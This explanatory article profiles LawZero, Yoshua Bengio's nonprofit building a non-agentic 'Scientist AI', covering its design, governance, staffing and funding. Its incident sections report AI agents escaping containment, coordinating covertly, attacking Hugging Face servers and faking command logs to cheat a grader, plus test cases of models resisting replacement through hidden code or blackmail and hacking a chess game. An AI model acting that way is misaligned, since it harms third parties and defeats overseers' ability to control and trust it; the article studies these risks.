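# LawZero and its programme to build a non-agentic Scientist AI

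## LawZero and the kind of AI it wants to build

LawZero is a nonprofit research organisation in Montreal that is trying to build an advanced AI system with no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI models, launched it in June 2025. He and Sam Ramadori run it as co-presidents, with Bengio also serving as scientific director and Ramadori as executive director. The planned system, called Scientist AI, would estimate what is true and what would happen if somebody took a given action, but would not act itself. As of December 2026, LawZero had not released it. A 10 November article, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, described the system as still under construction, and in late November LawZero's research page listed papers but no usable system. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would give it up to C$300 million.

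The idea behind the project comes from how scientific theories work. Gravity pulls an apple to the ground in the same way no matter who is under the tree. In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview of the design, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues apply this to engineering. They propose that a machine could understand the world to any depth without preferring any outcome.

### Agents and predictors

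An agent chooses actions to bring about an outcome, while a predictor takes a question and returns an estimate. For example, a weather forecaster and a farmer both have to understand clouds, but the forecaster only puts the chance of rain at 70%, whereas the farmer, who wants a crop, decides whether to start the pumps. The forecaster can even predict what farmers will do at a 70% chance of rain without making that decision.

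The contrast is harder to maintain once people act on forecasts. Suppose the forecaster's pay rose with umbrella sales. Gloomier forecasts would sell more umbrellas, and a forecaster who exaggerated the chance of rain for that reason would be using forecasts to influence the world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the mathematical paper that LawZero released in July 2026, distinguishes honest prediction of what agents do from prediction intended to influence events. LawZero's main method for keeping predictions honest is consequence invariance, the requirement that the training signal never depend on what the system's answers cause in the world.

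Fornasiere and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to the system. A scale can only display a weight, whereas a language model with internet access can send email, query databases and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing. Intelligence is skill at acquiring and using knowledge through learning, memory and inference. LawZero wants to build AI that is highly intelligent but has limited affordances and goal-directedness.

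Their notion of a goal is broader than the everyday one. In an example adapted from theirs, a program learns to sort medical scans into "tumour" and "no tumour" by matching its estimates to the recorded diagnoses. It has no goal, because only the observations affect its estimates. If the developer makes tumour cases count double, the program has a preference, and its estimates lean toward "tumour" more than the evidence supports. A hospital might well want that extra caution, but in LawZero's scheme it would have to go into the rule that people set for acting on the estimate, and the estimate itself would stay neutral.

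Fornasiere and colleagues argue that removing any one of intelligence, goals and affordances (the means to act on the world) cuts the risk substantially. A brilliant, goal-directed system with no affordances cannot affect the world, and a brilliant system with vast affordances but no goals has no reason to use them toward any particular end. The claim about affordances is weaker than it looks, because a system that only answers questions can still affect the world through people who trust its answers and act on them. Safety therefore depends mostly on the absence of goals. But a system without goals can still do damage by mistake if it controls a power station, so it makes sense to limit affordances as well.

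### Probabilities, and what a guardrail does with them

Scientist AI would answer in probabilities. When LawZero launched, Fortune (2025) reported that LawZero's models would give the probability that a response is correct, whereas current systems give a definitive answer. Many of the questions LawZero has in mind concern single events, such as whether a particular spacecraft will reach orbit. There is no long run of identical launches from which to calculate a frequency, so the probability has to express how strongly the evidence supports a statement, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). This is called a degree of belief.

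Bayes' rule tells a reasoner how to change such a belief when evidence comes in, and the belief after the change is the posterior. Here is a made-up case. An AI agent proposes to run a script, and in the past 1 script in 100 has done harm. This one contains disguised code, which occurs in 90% of harmful scripts and 5% of harmless ones. The posterior probability of harm is

$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.15$$

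The evidence has raised the belief from 1% to about 15%, and the script is still probably harmless.

A guardrail makes this kind of estimate about another system's output or action and blocks that output or action if the estimate is above a threshold. With the threshold at 5%, it would stop the script. The right threshold depends on what could go wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which set out the plan for Scientist AI before LawZero existed, leaves humans to set the threshold according to their tolerance for risk.

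All of this depends on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the scripts that the guardrail rates at 15%, about 15% should turn out to be harmful. A useful guardrail must also distinguish harmful scripts from harmless ones, because one that rated every script at 1% would be perfectly calibrated in this example but would let all of them through. Calibration is hard to check for the rare, catastrophic harms that LawZero most wants to prevent, because checking it requires counting outcomes.

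### Where unwanted goals would come from

LawZero exists because Bengio thinks the usual way of training AI produces goals that nobody intended. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that arises from training without any designer specifying it and that may not show in the system's stated answers. This behaviour can be as mild as flattery or as serious as deception or resistance to shutdown.

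Bengio gives the fullest account of the mechanism in his September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* In pretraining, the first of two training stages, a leading model learns to imitate a huge amount of human writing, along with images and video. The people who wrote the text were pursuing goals, and a model that imitates their writing picks up some of those goals. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* gives shutdown as an example: people generally do not want to die, and AI systems have resisted being switched off.

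The next stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, in which the developer gradually adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Bengio describes three regimes. In one, the model learns to write out a private chain of thought that helps it solve problems with checkable answers. Agentic training teaches it to complete tasks in the outside world by using software tools and dealing with people. Alignment training rewards behaviour that human raters approve of, or that another AI system predicts they would approve of. The rewards stop when training ends, but the network continues to behave as if it were still receiving them. Bengio adds that "seek" and "try" are shorthand here, as when people say a plant seeks sunlight, and that his argument does not require the system to have experiences.

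Approval is a poor training target because a model can earn it in unwelcome ways. Raters often score a pleasant answer above a true one, which teaches the model sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. A deceptive answer also scores well if the rater misses the deception. Self-preservation can arise without raters because staying in operation helps with almost any task. A system that searches well for ways to finish its tasks may therefore adopt it as an instrumental goal, one pursued because it helps achieve another.

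Bengio and colleagues argue that choosing the goal more carefully would help only so far. Goals stated in ordinary language have loopholes, much as laws do, and a strong optimiser will find them, a problem called goal misspecification. Even if the goal is stated perfectly, the model may learn a slightly different one that agrees with it on every training example but differs from it in use, which is called goal misgeneralization. A model might also seize control of the mechanism that assigns the reward. One leading developer had already seen a model make unsuccessful attempts at this.

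Bengio leaves fairly open how much imitation and reward each contribute to unwanted goals in AI systems. He calls his explanations hypotheses, and suggests that self-preservation follows from goal-seeking and that imitation may reinforce it. A model that resists shutdown is therefore weak evidence for either explanation. Fornasiere and colleagues grant that a language model which merely reproduces the statistics of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, though instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or the software around it can easily make it so. If reward were the only cause, a developer could get a fairly safe predictor by stopping after pretraining. LawZero also intends to rewrite the training data to distinguish established facts from things somebody said, and the safety argument for that extra work depends on imitation being a real source of goals.

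### The incidents of 2026

Bengio wrote his essay after a summer in which, by his account, AI agents did things that would count as crimes if a person did them. He says they escaped containment to cheat on their tasks while trying to avoid detection, and coordinated toward goals nobody had specified, including cyberattacks. Most of the reports he links to in that passage concern a single case at OpenAI in July 2026.

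OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), confirms most of this. OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and meant to keep the agents off the internet and mostly apart from one another. But the agents left messages for each other in a shared internal software store, reached the internet through it, and then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

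Most of the agents were trying to get a passing grade. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their improvised message board. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they had read that the grader also checked how a solver reached it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the days of intrusion did not raise their scores.

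This fits the part of Bengio's diagnosis about reward. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more frequent over one training run and that training then reinforced it. It also believes the unauthorised messaging grew out of exercises in which agents were free to cooperate.

Two of his phrases are slightly overstated, though. The testers did ask for solutions, so the cyberattack was mostly a means to a goal they had specified; only some agents dropped their own task to gather access and credentials for the group. The agents were also mainly concerned with avoiding detection by the automatic scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a separate inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which had about 1,300 transcripts. About 1,200 agents used the message board in the week under study, and 700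 joined the attack on Hugging Face. More than 96 transcripts contained deliberately faked command records, but the fakes that the investigators saw were all trials that were easy to notice, and agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

The case provides almost no evidence about imitation and has little to do with self-preservation. The agents also behaved differently from one another. Some read the message board, judged the attack unethical and stayed out, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

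### Whether to take the goals out

OpenAI drew a different lesson from the same events. It is keeping goal-seeking models but changing how it trains and contains them. The new training rewards a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and teaches it to distrust unauthorised instructions. OpenAI also has monitors read the models' written reasoning, and it isolates the code the models run more strictly. It has some evidence for this approach. In a test it built after the incident, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. Bengio expects such behaviour to grow more severe with capability unless developers revisit the principles of training. One test modelled on an incident that OpenAI had already studied does not settle who is right about stronger models.

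Researchers disagree on whether removing an AI's goals is necessary, sufficient or practical. Bengio and OpenAI are divided on necessity. On sufficiency, LawZero claims only that its July 2026 safety case, a structured argument with stated assumptions, covers the risk that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. The case does not cover deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes. Malicious users could still ask dangerous questions of a predictor that has no intentions of its own, so Fornasiere and colleagues want to restrict access and use a second copy of the system to filter out harmful queries.

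Practicality may be the hardest of the three. Customers pay for finished work, and a system that only estimates probabilities does not complete tasks by itself, so a company that gave up agents would probably lose business to its rivals. Bengio and colleagues accept that society may build agents despite the risks, and LawZero's plans allow for this.

LawZero foresees three uses for Scientist AI. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an AI agent's next action does harm and block the action if the chance is too high. As a research aid, it would propose hypotheses and help scientists choose experiments in fields such as medicine and climate science. It would also serve as a basis for safer agents. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) presented non-agentic AI as the first step toward safe agents. LawZero was already researching how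 to extend Scientist AI in this way in July 2026, although its safety case did not cover such extensions.

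## Founding, leadership and academic partners

LawZero grew out of a change in Bengio's research. In early 2023 he tried ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier, and its command of language impressed and alarmed him. According to Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, Bengio was then the lead signatory of an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their powerful models for six months so that researchers could work out safety rules. The companies carried on, and Bengio concluded that public warnings were not enough.

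In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter of October 2026, Bengio (2026) admits that he long played down colleagues' arguments that the field was building something unsafe. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix in time. He calls this motivated reasoning, because he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, reports that Bengio felt "desperate" three years earlier, when he began to see the danger and had no idea how to remove it.

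Work on what became LawZero began in the spring of 2024. Mila, the Montreal AI research institute that Bengio founded, incubated the project, and private donors supported it. Bengio and his colleagues published the plan for Scientist AI in February 2025. LawZero (2025) announced its launch on 3 June 2025, with a technical team of "over 15" researchers.

In *Introducing LawZero*, his post about the launch, Bengio described three cases that worried him. One AI model learned that a new version was about to replace it and secretly embedded its code in the system where the new version would run. Anthropic's Claude 4 could choose to blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement. Another model was losing at chess and hacked the computer to force a win. All three cases came from tests, so they were better evidence of what the models could do than of how often they would do it in ordinary use. Bengio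 compared AI development to driving up an unfamiliar mountain road in thick fog, without guardrails, with his children and students in the car.

LawZero takes its name from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). Asimov's robots originally obeyed three laws, the first of which protects individual human beings. Decades later he added a Zeroth Law that overrides the others. As SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics* words it, this law forbids a robot to harm humanity or, "by inaction", to let humanity come to harm. The name suits LawZero's purpose better than it suits the planned non-agentic AI, because a machine forbidden to allow harm through inaction would have to be an agent.

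### Who runs LawZero

Bengio launched LawZero as its president and scientific director, and became co-president when Sam Ramadori joined a few months later. When it appointed Ramadori, LawZero said that Bengio would lead the science and Ramadori would be responsible for operations and strategy. Ramadori's previous job was chief executive of BrainBox AI, a startup that uses AI to make buildings more energy-efficient. He had also been a managing partner at two investment firms, Walter Capital Partners and Dundee Sarea. At BrainBox he handled fundraising as well as day-to-day management, according to Ivey Business School's *Sam Ramadori*. LawZero needs his fundraising experience because its plans require far more money than its first donors gave.

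Bengio is also still a professor at the Université de Montréal. The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems* reported in 2025 that he planned to step down as Mila's scientific director to focus on LawZero. By January 2026, LawZero described him as Mila's founder and scientific adviser.

Catherine Saine is vice-president of development and operations. She moved to LawZero from Mila in late 2025 and has since answered journalists' questions about federal funding and how companies might use LawZero's work.

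LawZero has two senior directors on the technical side. Iulian Serban, in charge of research and development, wrote his doctorate under Bengio and Joëlle Pineau and then founded Korbit Technologies. LawZero wrote when it hired him that Korbit's learning platform had helped teach software engineering and data science to more than 20,000 students, and that its code reviewer had found bugs for hundreds of software companies. He also co-wrote *The Scientist AI* with Fornasiere and colleagues. Philippe Beaudoin, senior director for research, co-founded the Quebec company Element AI in 2016 and later started Waverly, which explored new kinds of social network, according to LawZero. LawZero's *Team* page in June 2026 also listed vice-presidents for talent, legal affairs and communications.

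### The board and the advisory council

On 15 January 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a board of six directors:

- Maria Eitel, the chair, founded the Nike Foundation and Girl Effect, which works with adolescent girls in poverty.
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, once a judge on California's highest court, heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.
- Yuval Noah Harari is a historian and the author of *Sapiens*.
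- Valérie Pisano is president and chief executive of Mila.
- Sir John Rose ran the engine maker Rolls-Royce from 1996 to 2011.
- Yoshua Bengio holds the sixth seat. Ramadori is not a director.

LawZero also set up a Global Advisory Council, whose first member was Stefan Löfven, prime minister of Sweden from 2014 to 2021. Jacinda Ardern, prime minister of New Zealand from 2017 to 2023, joined him in March 2026. She co-founded the Christchurch Call, in which governments and technology companies work together against terrorist content online, and LawZero may one day need a similar kind of agreement. Council members are unpaid, according to LawZero's *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand* (2026). That announcement still listed all six directors. The team page in June showed only five, including Bengio and the chair, but it may have been incomplete.

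Bengio wants a board because he thinks even a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands. He told Goldman that LawZero would face hard decisions about whom to work with, how to share its results and how to keep them from becoming "a tool of domination". According to LawZero's announcement, the board and council are also to oversee strategy and protect the mission, and their priorities for the first year were fundraising, computing power and a larger international presence. These duties can conflict, because directors who have to find money for computers have a reason to welcome a rich partner they might otherwise turn away.

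Four of the six directors hold no other position at LawZero or Mila, so they can outvote the other two if each director has one vote. But Bengio is the only AI researcher on the board, so the other directors would need outside advice to judge independently whether Scientist AI works as he expects.

### How independent LawZero is

At its launch, LawZero said it was a nonprofit "to ensure it is insulated from market and government pressures". Nonprofit status means LawZero has no owners to whom it could pay profits. Bengio stressed this in his October letter, writing, "We answer to no shareholders." But nonprofit status does not guarantee insulation from those pressures, because a nonprofit can still sell products, license its technology and depend on a few large backers.

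Campus Technology reported in 2025 that LawZero would reject profit motives, and a year later Patriquin found its staff developing products for sale. The two reports are compatible, since a nonprofit can spend its sales revenue on its mission. Ramadori told Patriquin that the staff would open champagne if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. He may well mean it, but his intentions would not bind his successors.

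Written rules could do that, but LawZero has not made them public. Its January announcement named the recruiters Egon Zehnder, the nonprofit consultants Bridgespan Group and the law firm Borden Ladner Gervais as having helped with appointments and governance, but it did not include the bylaws or the directors' voting rights. Outsiders therefore cannot tell who appoints and removes directors, or whether the board could block a deal that both co-presidents wanted. LawZero also has no public licensing rules that establish who may use Scientist AI, for what purposes, and whether one company or government could buy exclusive rights.

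OpenAI's history shows why such rules matter. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit arm in 2019 because it needed more money for computing than donors were giving. When LawZero launched, Bengio told the Financial Times that he doubted commercial labs such as OpenAI would stay true to their original missions, The Decoder reported. He also pointed out that OpenAI had disbanded its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. LawZero could come under the same financial pressure, since Bengio writes of a plan to secure "billions more". LawZero may have legal barriers to creating a for-profit arm, but outsiders cannot check this without the bylaws.

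The claim about governments has held up less well than the claim about markets. In autumn 2025 Ramadori joined the task force that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, had set up to advise on a national AI strategy (LawZero, 2025). In February 2026 Solomon said that the federal government had signed a letter of intent to back LawZero. The Logic reported that the strategy, published in June, cited LawZero and Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models, as Canadian makers of foundation models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT. The strategy proposed to treat such models as "strategic assets" that would stay anchored in Canada. The joint commitment from Canada and Germany followed in September.

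This gives Ottawa both an interest in LawZero's work and some leverage over it. It doesn't show that Ramadori's seat on the task force earned LawZero any favours, or that Ottawa has asked for anything in return. LawZero wants AI to be a global public good, but Ottawa might object to LawZero sharing its methods with a foreign developer if it regarded them as a national asset. LawZero would find it hard to ignore an objection from a major funder.

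LawZero has also stopped claiming to be insulated from government pressure. By mid-2026 the description in Civic Tech Field Guide's *LawZero* claimed insulation only from "market pressures". LawZero used the same phrase on its home page in early December and thanked its "government partners" there. It made the change before the September commitment, though not necessarily before Ottawa's letter of intent. The newer claim is easier to defend, because public money reduces the need to find paying customers quickly.

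### Mila, MATS and the universities

Mila is by far LawZero's closest partner. LawZero works on the second floor of Mila's headquarters, in Montreal's Mile-Ex neighbourhood, and calls Mila its "operating partner", though it does not define the term in its announcements. Mila has also supplied people, including Saine. Pisano's seat on the board gives Mila a say in LawZero's decisions. Her position could become awkward if the two organisations disagreed over space, staff or the ownership of an invention, because she would have duties to both.

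In return, LawZero gives researchers from Mila a place to work on safety with more money and a narrower goal than a university group usually has. One example is Jean-Pierre Falet, who earned a medical degree at McGill University in 2017, completed a residency in neurology, and then developed machine-learning methods for choosing treatments for individual patients. He is now a research scientist at LawZero, where he designs AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees while finishing a doctorate under Bengio at Mila and the Université de Montréal. Such double ties are common in AI research, but they mean that a doctoral student who came to doubt the programme would have to disagree with a supervisor and an employer at the same time.

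Falet is also a mentor at MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced researchers. LawZero hosted a stream (a mentored group) there in summer 2026. It supplied the mentoring and research problems, and MATS supplied the trainees, whom LawZero could observe at work before deciding whether to hire any. MATS's *Jean-Pierre Falet* lists his fields as agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems), monitoring, control, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), scalable oversight (supervising AI whose work people cannot easily check) and tests for dangerous capabilities. Most of these fields concern testing and supervising AI systems, so they are closer to LawZero's guardrail than to the mathematics of the Predictor, the core component that assigns probabilities to statements.

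Researchers at other institutions also contribute. Michael Cohen, second author of the February 2025 plan, worked at the University of California, Berkeley. In June 2026, LawZero's team page listed academics from Berkeley, Stanford, the University of Toronto, the Université de Montréal and Polytechnique Montréal. It also listed the heads of METR and Transluce, which independently examine AI models, and the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. These people could give LawZero technical criticism that most of its directors cannot, but being listed does not show how often LawZero asks for their advice or acts on it.

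### Staff numbers and recruitment

LawZero has grown steadily but is still small. It had about 15 researchers in June 2025. The Globe and Mail reported about 30 employees in February 2026, and Patriquin reported roughly 40 in July. The later figures also include staff in areas such as law, fundraising and communications, so the research team has grown less than the totals suggest.

The published staffing targets are much higher and vary by speaker. The Globe and Mail reported in February that LawZero planned to pass 100 employees within a year. Solomon said in a speech in New Delhi that month that LawZero was raising money to reach more than 200 (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*). Ramadori told Patriquin in July that he could see the staff growing to 100 within the next year and to well over 300 in later years. The deadline for reaching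 100 therefore moved from about February 2027 to about July 2027. LawZero added around two people a month between February and July, and would have to add five a month to meet the later deadline. The government money makes that pace more affordable than it was when Ramadori spoke.

LawZero has sent researchers to meet the international AI community and "recruit top talent", but the listings site Clera showed no research posts at LawZero in August 2026. It showed five openings, all in Montreal, some of which were French and English versions of the same job. The three separate jobs were an administrator for the executive office, a science communications adviser and a senior developer to process machine-learning data. The developer job would fit LawZero's plan to rewrite its training data. Sites like Clera often miss openings, and LawZero may find researchers in other ways.

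In his October letter, addressed to the researchers he had trained and those who had "trained on my work", Bengio asked people who truly put safety first to leave the companies building the most advanced AI. He thinks safety teams there are not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because safety work can conflict with the companies' main aim of shipping the next model. He argues that the chief executives talk about catastrophe but act as though shareholders, profits and rivals left them no choice. He does not expect governments to regulate in time. LawZero and similar groups lack time and people, and staff who resign could join them.

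He quotes Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic a few weeks earlier. Coxon described near-resignation among colleagues, who accepted that the race was happening and focused on making their own work as safe as possible.

Bengio concedes that people inside the companies have far more information and resources for making a difference than the public does, which is a serious reason to stay. Employees who test a model before release may be able to delay it or change its safeguards, and they would lose that ability by resigning. If the most safety-minded employees all left, the companies would also have fewer people likely to object to a reckless decision. The appeal is more persuasive for employees who have concluded that their safety work mainly helps the next model ship on time.

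Bengio is also recruiting for his own organisation, and the motivated reasoning he sees in his younger self could affect LawZero as easily as it affects OpenAI or Anthropic. He told Goldman that his work at LawZero had made him "very confident" that AI without hidden goals is possible. He also acknowledged that few of the researchers and organisations concerned with catastrophic AI risk share his optimism, so an engineer who leaves a leading company for LawZero is relying on a minority view.

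## Funding: philanthropic donors, then Canada and Germany

Philanthropic donors funded LawZero's first year, and two governments have promised much of its later funding. LawZero had raised about US$30 million when it launched in June 2025, and more than US$35 million after a Gates Foundation grant that August. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (about US$216 million), roughly six times the donors' total. Both contributions were still only planned in early November, and Germany's depended on a step at the European Commission.

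### The first donors

Four of the launch donors were already well known for funding work on AI risk. Jaan Tallinn is one of the engineers who built Skype. Schmidt Sciences distributes money from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies and organised the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause.

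Patriquin also names the Silicon Valley Community Foundation as a backer. Much of that foundation's work is managing charitable accounts for wealthy people, who recommend grants that the foundation makes in its own name, so the donor can stay anonymous. The published totals do not break the money down by donor, so it is unclear whether LawZero relied mainly on one donor.

Some reports put the launch sum at $40 million, but this is the same money in Canadian dollars. Bloomberg Government's *Bill Gates’ Breakthrough, BMW and Canada Back Lithium Refiner* (2026) equated C$15 billion with US$10.8 billion in January, and at that rate of 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, US$30 million is about C$42 million. The same confusion later affected the government money. The German version of LawZero's press release, issued through a financial news service (LawZero, 2026), gave the sum as up to 300 million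 US dollars in its headline. That would be about C$417 million, well above what the two governments had announced.

The Gates Foundation's grant was for new algorithms and new benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems). The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* reports that LawZero did not disclose the amount but said its total funding had risen from US$30 million to more than US$35 million. The grant was therefore probably around US$5 million, though both totals are rounded and other donors may have given money in between. Benchmarks are fairly safe for a foundation to fund, because other researchers could use a good test of honesty or calibration even if LawZero never finished Scientist AI.

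In July 2026 LawZero also received a gift of computing resources from NVIDIA, the company whose chips most leading AI developers use to train their models. LawZero (2026) said it would use the resources to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale. It did not say how much the gift was worth or how long it would last. The gift lets LawZero spend more of its cash on salaries.

### How long the first money would last

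Bengio said at the launch that US$30 million would last LawZero about 18 months. At that rate, about US$1.7 million a month, the money would run out around December 2026, and another US$5 million would fund it until about March 2027.

Actual spending has probably been even lower than this. If each employee costs US$200,000 a year, including benefits and office space, the roughly 40 people who worked at LawZero in July 2026 would cost about US$670,000 a month, and the 15 or so researchers of June 2025 would have cost only US$250,000. So unless LawZero spent heavily on computing from the start, it probably spent less than its average budget in the first months and had some money left for later. A single large training run could use up those savings quickly.

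Ramadori told Patriquin in July that he was already asking the federal government for support, partly to pay for growth and computing. This suggests LawZero needed government money mainly to expand. With 40 employees and no large training runs, it could probably have continued into 2027 without that money.

### From a letter of intent to a commitment

The government money grew out of Canada's separate talks with LawZero and Germany. Canada and Germany announced a Canada-Germany Digital Alliance in December 2025. On 14 February 2026 they signed a joint declaration on AI and launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance to build up their own AI capacity and depend less on foreign technology. The declaration did not promise money, but it identified the work of LawZero and similar organisations on "safe-by-design" AI as a potential area for future cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's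 *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

Five days later Solomon announced Ottawa's letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. Such a letter usually records a plan to reach an agreement and does not oblige either party to pay. Hemmadi reported that LawZero could not yet say how much it wanted from Ottawa or in total. *Ottawa plans major investment in LawZero to support AI safety*, a summary of a Globe and Mail report, cited a source who put the amount under discussion at more than $100 million. Canada's eventual share was C$150 million, roughly in line with the source's figure.

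Prime Minister Mark Carney announced Canada's national AI strategy on 4 June, and Solomon promoted it in Montreal the next day, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). The strategy cited LawZero alongside Cohere, which gave LawZero political standing. During the rollout, Solomon described LawZero's system as a way to oversee the AI agents that leading companies were releasing. But LawZero was still waiting for its money, and in mid-July Ramadori would not give details of the talks.

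Canada and Germany announced the commitment on 16 September at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montreal. The Canadian government had taken seven months from the letter of intent to announce an amount.

### What the two governments promised

*Solomon's Berlin Meetings Put Canada-Germany AI Cooperation in Focus*, published by EconoTimes on 4 November, gives the clearest account of the split. It reported that Canada planned to invest C$150 million and Germany €100 million. At C$1.50 to the euro, the two shares are equal and total C$300 million. The Canadian government expected the project to create 360 full-time jobs in Canada.

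News coverage sometimes made the money sound more certain than it was. Riehl (2026) wrote in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that LawZero had "secured" C$300 million, but LawZero called it a commitment of "up to" that amount, so it could receive less. Canadian federal agencies often fund large projects by reimbursing approved costs as the recipient incurs them, so a project that hires slowly or buys fewer computers gets less. The governments may have agreed on a different method for LawZero.

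Solomon was in Berlin in early November for Germany's Digital Summit, where he met Karsten Wildberger, the German minister for digital transformation. They discussed the Sovereign Technology Alliance, AI safety and common standards. EconoTimes reported that Ottawa's statement on the visit included no new funding terms or deadlines. It is therefore unclear how many years the money is meant to cover, when payments would start and whether either government has signed a contract with LawZero.

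Germany's contribution depends on notification involving the European Commission, according to EconoTimes. EU law restricts subsidies that could distort competition between companies in the single market, and a member state normally has to notify the Commission of a large subsidy and wait for approval before paying it. Many research grants are exempt up to set ceilings, but €100 million for one recipient is probably above them. The rules are also less strict for research bodies that publish their results and sell nothing, but LawZero may not count as one because it is developing products for sale.

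A hydrogen scheme shows how long this can take. In July 2024 the Government of Canada (2024) committed up to C$300 million to support trade in clean hydrogen with Germany. It hoped to launch an auction for the money by the end of that year, once the Commission had reviewed the rules and Germany had made a similar commitment. The Commission approved Germany's €200 million share on 15 January 2026, 18 months after Canada's announcement, according to *Canada-Germany joint €400 million H2Global green hydrogen auction* (2026), a note by the law firm King & Spalding.

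With the same delay, Germany's money would not reach LawZero until about March 2028. The wait will probably be shorter, because a grant to one research organisation is simpler than an international auction, and the two governments may have spent much of those 18 months designing the auction. But LawZero would be taking a risk if it signed long contracts assuming the German money would arrive in 2027.

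Canada's C$150 million would be enough to keep LawZero running in the meantime, if Ottawa is willing to pay before Germany does. In the hydrogen scheme, Canada's money was tied to a similar commitment from Germany. For LawZero, however, EconoTimes mentions a condition only on the German share, which suggests that Ottawa could start paying on its own.

### What the money would buy

LawZero plans to open an office in Berlin, hire more researchers in several countries and get much more computing power. Riehl reported that LawZero would set up dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada with two Canadian data centre companies, Hypertec and 5C. LawZero calls this infrastructure "sovereign", a word governments use for computers on their own territory that foreign companies or governments cannot easily cut off. LawZero says it needs the computers to do its research at scale, and wants to keep its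 critical infrastructure and expertise in Canada.

A safety lab that rents computers from Microsoft, Google or Amazon depends on companies that build or invest in the AI models it hopes to check. Dedicated machines would reduce that dependence, although their chips would probably still come from NVIDIA. But a commitment to Canadian machines could stop LawZero from moving to a cheaper supplier elsewhere.

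The budget depends heavily on how long the money has to last and on whether Germany pays. This table assumes that LawZero receives the full amounts and spends them evenly, and that Germany's share equals Canada's.

| Years of spending | Canada and Germany, per month | Canada alone, per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | US$9.0 million | US$4.5 million |
| 3 | US$6.0 million | US$3.0 million |
| 5 | US$3.6 million | US$1.8 million |
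| 10 | US$1.8 million | US$0.9 million |

Over five years, the Canadian and German shares together would give LawZero about twice the US$1.7 million a month it budgeted for at launch. Canada's share alone would barely match that budget and would have to pay for a much larger staff.

The promised jobs would use up much of this money. Employing 360 people at C$200,000 a year each would cost C$72 million a year, so C$300 million would last just over four years, with nothing left for computing. LawZero may hire gradually, and Ottawa's count may include jobs at suppliers such as the data centre companies. Otherwise, LawZero will need more money well before it reaches 360 employees.

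Leading AI companies can raise far more money than LawZero, which helps explain why Bengio is talking about raising billions more. Patriquin gives OpenAI's valuation in March 2026 as US$852 billion, nearly 4,000 times the entire Canadian and German commitment. A valuation is what investors think a whole company is worth, so this comparison does not show the difference in research budgets.

Sales might eventually bring in some of that. Patriquin cites a forecast by the market research firm Precedence Research that worldwide sales of products for managing AI's trust, risk and security problems will grow nearly 500%, to US$21 billion, by 2035. He also reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI, so companies may have a financial reason to buy a guardrail. Catherine Saine told him that LawZero might build its methods into the products of companies such as Cohere. But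 the forecast covers every seller in the market, and in July LawZero had not settled what its own product would be, so it cannot count on sales to fill a gap if the government money comes late.

### Whether funders could steer the research

The Gates grant is the clearest example of a funder influencing LawZero's work, since it pays specifically for benchmarks and algorithms. This kind of influence is ordinary and fairly harmless, because the foundation chose among things LawZero already wanted to do. Bengio and his colleagues published the plan for Scientist AI, including the guardrail, in February 2025, before the Gates grant or any known government commitment, so none of that money can have shaped the original idea.

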